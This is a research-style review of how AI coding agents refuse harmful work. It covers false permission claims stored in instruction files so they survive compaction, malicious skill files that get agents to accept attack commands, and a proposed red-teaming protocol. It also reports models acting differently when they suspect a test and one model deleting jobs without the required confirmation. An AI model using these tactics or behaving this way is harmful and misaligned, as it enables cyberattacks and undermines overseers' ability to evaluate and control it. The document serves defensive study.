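Tests of agents need to check text responses for harm separately from tool calls. Mistral 7B used the web tool on only 7.8% of Nawal's harmful requests, but it often answered without the tool, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. It was one of the more harmful models in the test, yet it would have looked like the safest if only tool calls had been counted.

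Both papers use older open models, and neither tests cyberattacks through a full coding-agent loop. They support the claim that a model that refuses a request in chat won't necessarily refuse it when given tools, but they don't measure the gap for a current model in Claude Code or Codex.

### The two scores for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful single-turn prompts and an 89.00% refusal rate on malicious prompts in Claude Code. The 7.34-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the agent, because the prompts differ. The scores also measure different behaviour, since a model can give a harmless response without refusing.

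A difference in subject matter alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses 89% of malicious coding requests and 99% of all other harmful requests, whether or not it has tools. It would refuse 96.5% of requests in a chat test where a quarter of them involve coding, and 89% in an agent test with only coding requests. The real gap between chat and agent refusal could also be larger than 7.34 points if the Claude Code prompts are easier to recognise as harmful than the chat prompts.

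Anthropic could measure how refusal differs between chat and an agent by sending the 61 malicious Claude Code prompts to Opus 5 in chat, ten times each, with the same grader and as much of the same system prompt as possible. It should also run the 61 permitted prompts in both settings to check for over-refusal.

### Possible causes of the gap

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that developers may have focused refusal training on chat. If so, a model given tools should refuse less often even in its first response. Gupta and colleagues found unsafe tool calls in a setup with no multi-step loop, so at least part of the problem can appear before a long task begins.

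The researchers also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones and is associated with refusal. Just before the model responded, this signal was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. Most of the prevented calls were not replaced by safer ones. The weaker signal therefore seems to be part of the cause of the unsafe calls, but it may have weakened partly because the tool requests were worded differently.

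Nawal and colleagues tested training more directly by training small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then checking whether the models still used the web tool for them. Among the combinations of model and training method that kept the model using the tool for benign requests, three reduced unsafe calls but didn't eliminate them. Refusal training in chat can therefore carry over to tool use, but not reliably. Developers probably need to include tool calls in refusal training and test the result in an agent.

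Another possible cause is that harm emerges over several steps. An agent may accept a reasonable first request and learn the real aim only after it has done most of the work. This fits the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that checking each step caught more harmful cases than checking the prompt. Gradual harm can't explain much of the gap in AgentHarm or in the JAWS-Bench comparison, because those requests stated the harmful aim at the start. It is likely to matter more when a user splits up an attack or hides its purpose.

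An agent's own earlier work may also make refusal less likely, since finishing a program may be the natural next step once the agent has planned it or written half of it. The JAWS-Bench logs are consistent with this, since models expanded small "educational" examples into full programs over later turns. But they did so after an automatic instruction to continue, and a chat model might have complied with the same instruction.

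AgentHarm compared runs with and without a setting, offered by some providers, that forces a model to use a tool. With the setting on, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3%, and its average score for completing the harmful tasks rose from 11.1% to 33.9%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that an initial tool call may signal to the model that it has already accepted the request. However, the setting also makes it harder to refuse immediately, and models sometimes start a harmful task and then refuse to finish it.

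A half-finished attack can make a model less likely to refuse, even when someone else wrote the code. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of JAWS-Bench requests that started from an empty folder, but with 98% of requests to complete a malicious file. The tasks were different, so the existing code may not explain the whole increase. A tester could isolate the effect of a model's own work by presenting the same unfinished program either as the result of the model's earlier steps or as another person's file. If the model refuses less often when the work appears to be its own, that would be good evidence of misplaced trust in that work. Similar refusal rates would suggest that existing work makes the next step look normal regardless of who wrote it.

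### How a failing agent can look safe

A low attack success rate can come from a lack of skill, as with the invented agent C earlier. AgentHarm scores agents on harmful tasks and gives partial credit for completing some of a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same average score on these tasks, although Llama refused fewer of them.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Average harm score | Harm score on tasks not refused | Score on benign tasks not refused |
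|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.45% | 14.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% |

Llama did about half as well as Sonnet on both harmful and benign tasks once it had accepted them. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama models often wrote tool calls in the wrong format, a fault that a developer could fix without changing which tasks the model refuses. If Llama had kept its refusal rate but matched Sonnet's performance on accepted harmful tasks, its harm score would have been about 27%, twice Sonnet's.

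The same problem can mislead someone comparing different kinds of attack. Across six models in JAWS-Bench, agents complied with 61% of requests that started from an empty folder, and 27% of these requests produced malicious code that ran without errors. When the agents had to complete a single malicious file, they complied more often (78%), but only 4% of requests produced code that ran without errors. In roughly half of the single-file runs, at least one edit failed because the editing tool made no replacement. A better editing tool could have turned many of these failures into working attacks.

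Ge and colleagues found an even clearer case in OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source coding agent, with a small CodeLlama model. It succeeded on only 5.73% of direct requests written as code, the lowest rate among the agents they tested on code. But it refused just 32.13% of the requests, and most of its other attempts failed. After the attacking model reframed the requests and corrected its own instructions, the agent's success rate rose to 62.40%.

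Benign tasks with similar steps can help testers distinguish caution from lack of skill. If an agent fails to move a harmless file across the practice network, its failure to steal one is weak evidence of good refusal training. Testers can also make the harmful task easier, for example by naming the tool to use first, as AgentHarm does in some versions. An agent that refused the original task should usually refuse the easier one too, but an agent that failed because it was confused may now complete the attack.

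## What is known about the force of persistent instructions

The cover story that GTG-2002 kept in a CLAUDE.md file might have worked just as well in an ordinary message. Persistence has an effect of its own only if an agent refuses more or less often when an instruction comes from a file, skill or saved memory than when the user types it. There are reasonable arguments for either outcome, but most published experiments test something slightly different.

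### Why a stored instruction might weaken refusals

A stored instruction, such as one in the project's CLAUDE.md, is part of the model's input at every step. In a short session this gives it no advantage over a typed message, since the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. In a longer session, compaction can remove a claim that the user typed but not one in CLAUDE.md.

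Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent refuses at 1% of steps when it can see a claim of permission and at 5% when it can't. A job takes 100 independent steps, with compaction halfway through. If the claim is in the instruction file, the agent finishes without refusing about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the user typed the claim once and the summary omits it, that falls to about 5% (0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰). An attentive user could retype the claim after compaction, so part of the file's advantage is that nobody has to remember to.

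Starting a new session also favours the attacker. When an agent refuses, its objection stays in the conversation and may make it more cautious on later turns. A new session loads the user's file again but drops the objection, unless the agent saved a note about it.

Where persistent instructions are placed may also give them more authority, depending on the harness. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, so the file formally ranks no higher than what the user types. But a user can also append text to the system prompt, which contains the harness provider's own rules. A model trained to follow those rules might give too much weight to the user's addition.

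System prompts can change how safely a model responds. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on single requests about disordered eating that posed a potential risk. Its responses were harmless 96.89% of the time with no system prompt and 99.67% of the time on claude.ai, which has one. But in longer simulated conversations about elections, 91% of responses were appropriate in both settings. These were chat tests, and the claude.ai prompt contains instructions to be more cautious, so the results don't show that a user's text could reduce caution by a similar amount.

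### Why it might make little difference

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, each policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, gives the order as root, system, developer and user, and links to the 18 December 2025 version of the spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi described an earlier version that put untrusted text last.

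OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) combines root-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, with defaults that they can change. For example, the model should refuse a request for help making a bomb because it conflicts with a hard rule, but it should generally go along with a request to be roasted, which conflicts only with a lower-ranked policy against abuse.

Under this ranking, a user can't make a forbidden attack acceptable by writing the request in AGENTS.md, however often the harness reloads it. Dual-use work is less clear, because if a provider's policy on some kinds of security testing is only a default, a stored instruction could legitimately change whether the agent should refuse.

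A ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions, and a false claim of permission doesn't conflict with any of them. If a file falsely states that the user tests networks under contract, the model may apply the rules correctly to a situation that doesn't exist.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a set of 596 prompts that test 225 points in the Model Spec. One point is that the model should follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority. The set averages fewer than three prompts per point. Each prompt is a short conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model still puts higher-authority instructions first after a hundred tool calls and a context compaction.

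Anthropic trains Claude to follow the values in a document called Claude's constitution, so OpenAI's exact order may not apply to Claude. But Anthropic makes a similar distinction between users and tool results. It describes a successful prompt injection as one that makes the model follow an instruction hidden in a tool result as if the user had given it.

An attacker who stores instructions in a file may even be more likely to be refused than one who types them once. If the file contains attack methods alongside the cover story, as GTG-2002's did, that evidence against the user is in the model's context on every turn and in each new session. If the user only typed it, compaction could remove an admission of criminal intent just as easily as a claim of permission.

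### Malicious skill files in two agents

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would accept harmful commands from skill files. The study used 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that defenders use to imitate attackers. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required part of setting up the project and also listed legitimate skills.

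The researchers then asked two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in the project. They turned off approval prompts and gave each run 120 seconds. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI accepted the harmful command 95.5% to 96.1% of the time and Qwen Code 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three language models acting as judges, and the higher figure also counts runs in which the agent had clearly committed to the command but the one judge that classified the run correctly was outvoted.

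Acceptance here means the agent said it would run the command or said it had done so. A separate check found evidence of execution in only one run. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive practice environment. But they also say 120 seconds was enough in preliminary runs for both agents to run or decline the command, so the time limit may not be the full explanation. The results show how often the agents agreed to run harmful commands, which could be much higher than the attack success rate.

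The table shows what the agents did, using the higher acceptance figures.

| Response to the harmful command | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 2,705 (96.1%) | 2,081 (74.0%) |
| Never mentioned it | 44 (1.6%) | 377 (13.4%) |
| Mentioned it but neither accepted nor declined | 50 (1.8%) | 186 (6.6%) |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 (0%) | 74 (2.6%) |
| Refused it as unsafe | 17 (0.6%) | 95 (3.4%) |

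Explicit safety refusals made up only 1.99% of all runs. Qwen Code looked safer mostly because it overlooked the command or carried on without it. Counting every run without acceptance as a refusal would raise Qwen Code's refusal rate from 3.4% to 26%.

Qwen Code's acceptance rate also depended heavily on the kind of attack. It accepted 87.2% of commands for gaining initial access to a system, but 38.5% of commands for sending stolen data elsewhere. Gemini CLI accepted about 95% of both. The gap between the two agents would therefore be much larger in a test that used only data theft than in one that used only initial access.

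### How far to trust the judges

The three judges agreed much more about Gemini CLI than about Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more judges. It was 0.51 for Gemini CLI and −0.06 for Qwen Code, which means less agreement than chance would produce.

The judges together marked about 63% of Qwen Code's runs as accepted, so two judges would agree on about 53% of runs by chance. The kappa of −0.06 means that they agreed on about 51%. For Gemini CLI, they marked about 93% as accepted, so chance agreement was about 88%, and actual agreement was about 94%. The kappa for Gemini CLI is only moderate despite this high agreement because nearly every run got the same label.

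The judges probably disagreed because they drew the line between refusal and acceptance in different places. Llama-3-8B marked 94.8% of Qwen Code's runs as accepted, Gemma-2-9B marked 72.3% and Mistral-7B marked 22.4%. With rates this far apart, kappa couldn't have been higher than about −0.04 even if all three had ranked the runs in the same order from clearest refusal to clearest acceptance, so the negative kappa doesn't show that they were guessing. This explanation fits the researchers' observation that Qwen Code often acknowledged the command and then turned to the coding task without clearly accepting or refusing the command.

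To check the majority vote, one of the researchers labelled 220 disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders, was 0.85 for Qwen Code and 0.83 for Gemini CLI. Using these labels, Yang and colleagues estimated that Qwen Code accepted 70.9% of the commands, with a 95% interval of 65.6% to 75.7%. This supports the main result, although a second person might have labelled some runs differently. The researchers also tried a stronger model as a tie-breaker, but its kappa with the human labels for Qwen Code was only 0.59 because it tended to judge the final outcome instead of what the agent said it would do.

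### What two agents can show

The study tested two agents, Gemini CLI running gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code running qwen3-coder-plus. It shows that a skill file can get a widely available agent to accept harmful commands, and that acceptance rates can differ by more than 20 percentage points between agents. Two agents are too few to estimate a typical rate for coding agents. Because each agent used a different model and a different harness, the results also can't separate the effects of the two.

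Every run used the same coding task and presented the command in the same way. Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk but accept that a different framing could give materially different rates. Some framings might produce lower ones.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of persistence either. It had no runs with the same command in the user's message, so we can't tell from the results whether the skill file made the agents less cautious. Each run was a single short session with an innocent user, and the skill files represented material from an outsider.

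### Protective rules in instruction files

If stored text can lead an agent towards harm, it might also restrain one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested this with a one-page rules file and four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts turned off. In separate projects, every agent except Gemini CLI also faced temptations to cross a security boundary, such as by using an access token that the task didn't need.

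A filter called a gate blocked and logged forbidden requests to a practice service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. The difference has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the file could have helped, made no difference or done some harm. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them.

Dhuri planned to repeat these runs without the gate, but a script error omitted the repeat runs, so the study can't compare how often agents would have crossed the boundaries with and without the rules file. The only runs without a gate used a neutral file of similar length, and a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. Dhuri concludes that "on what I could measure, the file acted as advice."

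Some smaller tests gave mixed results, with too few runs to settle anything. Without the rules file, OpenCode sent an access token it had found to the service in all five runs. With the file, the token never reached the service in five runs, though OpenCode tried to send it once and the gate blocked it. But the agents asked a person before a destructive action less often with the file (8 of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15).

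The file's clearest effect was on ordinary programming. One of its lines required a unique key with any request that someone might send twice, so that a payment wouldn't go through twice. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI added the key where the task hadn't mentioned one, and its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. With the neutral file, Codex CLI passed every test, so the rules themselves seem to have caused the drop.

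This finding shows that a stored rule can outweigh a user's current task in one agent and barely affect another, though it doesn't directly concern refusal. Testers who study persistence in only one agent could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the rest.

Dhuri also asked whether rules lose their force as work continues, but the result was inconclusive. It relied on automated warnings about possible bugs, and all 31 warnings that Dhuri checked were false alarms. The study was also meant to include a condition that repeated the rules at every step, which would have tested persistence more directly, but Dhuri never ran it. Dhuri alone wrote the rules, built the projects and graded the results, and each condition had only one scored run. But Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis code before the test and published the full records, so others can check the work.

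### Rules with a control behind them

The harness can enforce some written rules even when the model doesn't follow them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how common such rules are. A language model identified 870 security rules and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages.

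Between about 4% and 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block a specific command for publishing software, but it has no built-in control for a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because someone has to judge what counts as a secret. A reader of the instruction file can't tell which rules have a control available.

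Yan didn't test whether models obey the other rules, and a developer may not have turned on an available control. The extraction method found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules in a sample that a person read in full. Still, most of the rules it found depend on the model to interpret and follow them.

Yan also cites an earlier finding that removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%, so written limits can matter even when nothing enforces them. But models that improve in other ways don't necessarily follow such limits better. In its summary of Opus 5's alignment tests, Anthropic reports much less reckless behaviour overall, but says the model ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

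Other researchers have tried using skills to make agents refuse. *SkillShield* (2026) organises such a skill by the attacker's goal, because the same goal can appear as code, a summary or a list of steps. For each goal, it lists warning signs and briefly explains the harm. The skill instructs the agent either to refuse completely or to carry out the request normally, since a partly altered attack can still help an attacker. This rule seems sensible for openly malicious requests, but could increase over-refusal on dual-use work, where helping with part of the request may be the right answer.

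None of these protections does much to stop a malicious user who can remove them. Someone who controls a project can delete a protective skill, rewrite CLAUDE.md or change a permission setting. An organisation can prevent some of this by managing the settings itself, but a criminal using their own account controls those settings too.

### Why resistance to planted instructions is different

The Gray Swan benchmark results look much better. As noted earlier, the success rates within 15 attempts were 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models. Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran through public services that may have had some. If those safeguards had any effect, they probably made the gap between Claude and the other models look smaller than it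 is.

The scenarios build on a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read while doing a harmless task for its user. The attacker usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened.

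Even for planted instructions, the 2.0% figure depends on the attacker. Anthropic also tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that improves its methods through practice. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models and made 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Checks on incoming tool results reduced the 13 scenarios to four.

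None of this shows that agents resist a malicious user, whose instructions in CLAUDE.md do come from the user and fit the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a defence against planted rules, tests instruction files by removing the permissions they request, one at a time. If the agent can still complete the user's task, the permission was unnecessary and the file looks suspicious. For example, an agent doesn't need to upload an archive to rename a function. The method detected all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 benign ones. But if the user's task is to steal an archive, the agent needs permission to upload it, so the method would not flag the file.

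### When the user writes the harmful instruction

None of these studies measures how often an agent refuses when its own user has written the persistent instruction. Laboratories and government institutes also test agents and may have measured this. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5 comes closer than the planted-instruction tests, because it examined whether the model knowingly cooperated with misuse under a variety of system prompts. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperated less than any other model it tested. However, the assessment focused on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code, and the summary of its findings doesn't separate results for harmful system prompts from those for harmful messages.

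An openly harmful instruction might lead to more refusals the longer it stays in the agent's context, while a false claim of permission might lead to fewer. These effects could cancel out in an average, so testers should report results for each type of instruction separately.

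## Red-teaming persistent instructions step by step

Testers can measure the effect of a user-written instruction by giving an agent the same tasks with and without it. The protocol proposed here combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it in full. It has five arms, or groups of runs under the same conditions. The closest precedent is Dhuri's comparison of agents given a rules file, a neutral file of similar length or no file, though the rules were benign.

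### Choosing the stored text

The tester first decides where to store the text. The project instruction file is a sensible start because GTG-2002 used one, many products read it, and Claude Code reloads it after compaction. Results from skills are harder to interpret because the harness may load only a short description, so the agent may never read the claim. Results from saved memory are harder still to interpret because the model writes the memory and could reword or omit the claim. In each case, the tester should check the run log to confirm that the text reached the model.

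The text should belong to one general class, because a file that mixes several can't show which of them mattered.

| Class | Content | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed role | A false job or employer for the user | Whether the target's owner agreed to anything |
| Claimed permission | A false report that the owner has agreed to the work | Whether the report is true |
| Standing task | An order to carry on with one kind of work in every session | Who wants the work done, and why |

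A standing task is an order, so unlike a claim, it can't be false. To test one, the tester replaces the claim in the arms below with the order. Each class also needs several wordings, preferably written by different people. Testers can publish the class, location and length of the text without its wording, which gives other researchers enough information to write their own version.

### The five arms

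The example in the table is a claim of permission. The neutral sentence could be about a deadline, and the neutral file could describe code formatting.

| Arm | Instruction file | User's first message | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | None | Task and a neutral sentence | No |
| Neutral file | Neutral text | Task and a neutral sentence | No |
| Typed claim | Neutral text | Task and the false claim | No |
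| Stored claim | Neutral text with the false claim in place of one sentence | Task and a neutral sentence | No |
| Stored claim after compaction | Same as the stored-claim arm | Same as the stored-claim arm | Once, at a fixed step |

The typed-claim and stored-claim arms contain the same text, with the claim and one neutral sentence swapped, so a difference in their refusal rates can't come from the length or wording of the text. The refusal rates in the next table are invented.

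| Comparison | What changes | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No file and neutral file | The presence of any instruction file | 91% to 90% |
| Neutral file and typed claim | The claim | 90% to 80% |
| Typed claim and stored claim | The claim's location | 80% to 79% |
| Stored claim before and after compaction | The loss of detail from the conversation | 79% to 68% |

In this example, the claim lowers refusals by 10 percentage points, and storing it in the file makes almost no further difference. A tester who ran only the no-file and stored-claim arms would see a 12-point fall and might attribute it to the file, although typing the claim lowers refusals nearly as much.

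Compaction could make the agent refuse less often if the summary omits the agent's earlier objection, leaves out a sign that the user is lying, or repeats the false claim as fact. Testers should save every summary so they can check which of these happened. They can also make the comparison more precise by running a stored-claim session to a fixed step, copying its full state, and continuing one copy with the whole conversation and the other with the summary, so that both share the same history up to that step.

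If refusals fall after compaction, a sixth arm would help explain why. In this arm, the user would type the claim into the conversation instead of storing it in a file, so compaction might drop it from the summary. Suppose refusals fall by 11 points after compaction when the claim is stored, but by only 3 points when it is typed. The 8-point difference would be evidence that the file matters because it preserves the claim.

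### Tasks and sessions

Each arm needs both harmful and permitted tasks. Both sets of tasks should use the same claim of permission, but in the permitted runs it should be true and backed by records the agent can look up, as in the matched test of claimed permission. If a stored claim lowers refusals equally on both sets, the agent is probably accepting the claim without checking it.

A short session could contain one request and end within ten tool calls. A long one could require the agent to decide about 50 times whether to take a harmful step, which is still well below the average of 156 commands per session in the Mexican breach. The long sessions should begin with innocent work and introduce the harmful request at different points, some before compaction and some after it. If the request always came last, testers couldn't separate the effect of session length from that of late timing.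 Only long sessions need the compaction arm.

After a refusal, the tester should end the session and then ask the agent to continue the work, using the same neutral message each time. The test should cover both reopening the old conversation and starting a new session that omits the agent's objection, because an attacker can do either.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, Claude deleted 120 jobs in a resumed session without the required confirmation. A reminder added when the session resumed required the user to confirm any deletion in the current turn and limited earlier approvals to the action they covered. Claude quoted this rule in its private reasoning but decided that the user's earlier request to clean up a batch was enough. It treated an old approval as current despite an explicit reminder, and an attacker might exploit the same mistake by falsely claiming permission. The request was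 ordinary, though, so this was overreach and doesn't show that a refusal of an attack would fail.

### What to record and how to grade it

A single label for the whole session would hide when the agent gave in and whether it later stopped. The tester should record at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| First harmful action | The number of the tool call and its effect on the practice system |
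| Full harmful result | A program's check of the practice system, such as whether a marked file left it |
| Late refusal | A refusal that follows a harmful action |
| Refusal after resuming | The agent's actions when the same work continues |
| Outside block | A record that the harness or a safeguard stopped the action |
| Suspicion of a test | The agent's messages and any visible reasoning |

For each arm, the tester can then plot the share of sessions in which the agent has taken a harmful action by each step. The total should include sessions in which the agent refused and stopped, because leaving them out would overstate that share. If two arms both end at 30%, but one reaches it by step 2 and the other at step 45, only the second shows a refusal that weakened over time.

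Testers should use tool logs to determine whether the harmful action occurred. In the competition on planted instructions, Dziemian and colleagues used programs to check the agent's tool calls in 39 of 41 scenarios. In 32 of those, they also used a language model to judge the agent's final message. The same approach suits this protocol, since a program can detect that a file moved but may not recognise a refusal in prose.

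Graders, whether people or models, shouldn't know which arm a run came from. Dhuri replaced the names of the agent, project and arm with random codes before a first round of grading, but 21 of the 687 messages mentioned the rules file, which partly revealed the arm. Testers can remove such mentions and then ask the graders to guess the arm. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Measuring agreement also requires a second grader.

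Automatic phrase searches are a poor substitute for reading the messages. Dhuri confirmed 28 messages in which an agent asked for approval, but the original search had found only seven of them. A tester who screens messages this way should also read a random sample of those the search did not flag.

Before the first run, the tester should publish the main comparison, the definition of harm and the rule for excluding runs. The logs should record which model answered at each step. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI ran its default model because nobody had applied the planned setting, and Gemini CLI used two models within some steps. If the model differed like this between arms, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the file.

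### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose the agent refuses 90% of harmful tasks with a neutral file, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. A common target is 80% power at the 5% level. The test would then detect a real fall of that size four times out of five, and would report a difference one time in 20 when there was none. For independent tasks,

tasks per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

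= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 = 196.

The same formula gives a detectable fall of about 20 points with 61 tasks per arm, the number of malicious prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code test. With 15 runs per arm, as Dhuri had at each security boundary, it is about 42 points, though the approximation is rough for so few runs. Repeating each of the 61 prompts ten times does not produce 610 independent tasks.

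A test can therefore easily miss a real effect. Even with 196 tasks per arm and a 90% refusal rate in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. The tester could reasonably rule out a 10-point fall in the refusal rate but not a 4-point one, and should report the margin instead of concluding that the file had no effect.

Using the same tasks in every arm usually reduces the number required. If the agent refuses 13% of tasks only when the claim is absent and 3% only when it is present, refusals still fall by 10 points overall, but about 123 tasks are enough. Testing all four comparisons makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level among them to correct for this raises the requirement from 196 to about 279 independent tasks per arm. The tester could instead name one main comparison in advance, preferably between the typed and stored claims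 because it isolates the effect of storage.

The full design has nine setups, four arms with short sessions and five with long ones. Running 196 harmful and 196 permitted tasks in each setup takes 3,528 runs, which is expensive. A team with a smaller budget could begin with long sessions and only three arms, one with a neutral file, one with a typed claim and one with a stored claim. This takes 1,176 runs, and the team can add the other setups if the claim has an effect.

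### Lapses over a long session

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be likely to make one eventually. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has a 2% chance of taking a harmful step at each of 50 independent decisions. The share of sessions with at least one lapse is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A test with one decision per session would record a 98% refusal rate for the same agent.

Long sessions also magnify the effect of a stored instruction. If the instruction raised the chance of a lapse from 2% to 4% per decision, the share of sessions with a lapse would rise from 64% to 87%. To detect the difference, a tester would need about 1,140 single-decision tasks per arm, but only about 50 long sessions per arm. Those sessions would contain up to 2,500 decisions per arm, so they would reduce the work of writing tasks more than the amount of computing.

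These calculations depend heavily on decisions being independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If the agent always accepted the task in 2% of sessions and always refused it in the other 98%, the average rate per decision would still be 2%, but only 2% of sessions would have a lapse. The tester should measure lapses over whole sessions, because extrapolating from a short test could be wrong by a wide margin.

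### Attackers who adapt

The five arms need fixed text so that the tester can attribute a difference to the claim's location. Real attackers can revise their text. GTG-20006 kept refining its skills, and the attacker in the Mexican breach responded to an objection with a detailed playbook. An agent that refuses every instruction in a fixed set may therefore still accept an attacker's next version.

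In Anthropic's tests of planted instructions, a single attempt from Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5, so the two models looked similar. When Shade, the automated attacker, targeted them in coding scenarios, the rates were 7.03% and 0.56%. The different scenarios could explain part of the change, but anyone relying on the fixed set would have seriously underestimated the weakness of Opus 4.8.

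In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on every model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small number of skilled participants strongly influenced the totals, so a study with a few average attackers could miss much of the risk.

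After the fixed comparison, a second phase can add adaptive attackers. One group revises only what the simulated user types, and the other revises only the instruction file. Both groups get the same number of practice attempts and the same feedback from the agent. The tester then freezes each group's best text and runs it on tasks that weren't used for practice. If the file group does better, persistent instructions probably give a determined attacker an advantage that didn't show up with the fixed wording. The tester should report success by attempt and by task, because attackers can fail on most attempts and still succeed at least once on most tasks.

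The attacker can also be a model. In its automated audit of Opus 5, Anthropic used investigator models that could set the system prompt, play the user and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge scored many behaviours separately. Two of them, compliance with harmful system prompts and acceptance of permission claims the model couldn't verify, are closely related to user-written instructions. However, Anthropic averaged each score over about 3,200 investigations on very different subjects, and warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret. The audit is better suited to comparing models and finding examples than to estimating how often a coding agent would refuse.

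### Models that recognise a test

A model may refuse more often when it suspects a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that, on a set of 52 prompts, models refused in 63.3% of the runs where they mentioned that they might be in a test and in 36.3% of the runs where they didn't. The most blatantly harmful prompts might cause both suspicion and refusal, so the 27-point gap may exaggerate the effect of suspicion.

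*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites some causal evidence from a related behaviour, covert actions by models. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested led to less.

Models don't always say when they suspect a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into words. Its output showed signs that the model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, and in 16% of a destructive-coding test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users agreed to share. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes an expense audit in which the same kind of analysis turned up references to a lenient grader, although neither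 the prompt nor the model's visible text mentioned one.

Models mention being tested less often when the test is more realistic, but they may still be able to tell it from real use. The UK AI Security Institute used new methods to build a realistic environment and tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. But when testers asked it to tell real deployment records from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. The institute warned that it couldn't be confident that good results represented behaviour in deployment.

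Models may be less likely to suspect a test during longer tasks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, detected this suspicion in 19% of single-turn runs on dangerous tasks and 6% of runs in which the model acted step by step. Most cases of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one run, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but still followed the operator's instruction.

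Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use.

They prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal this difference. An agent that always refuses in tests and never refuses in real use averages 50% over an equal mix of the two, as does one that refuses half the time everywhere. In the case of refusals, a claim that an agent refuses at least 80% of attacks in real use would be false if it refused 90% in a test and its refusal rate was more than 10 points lower in real use.

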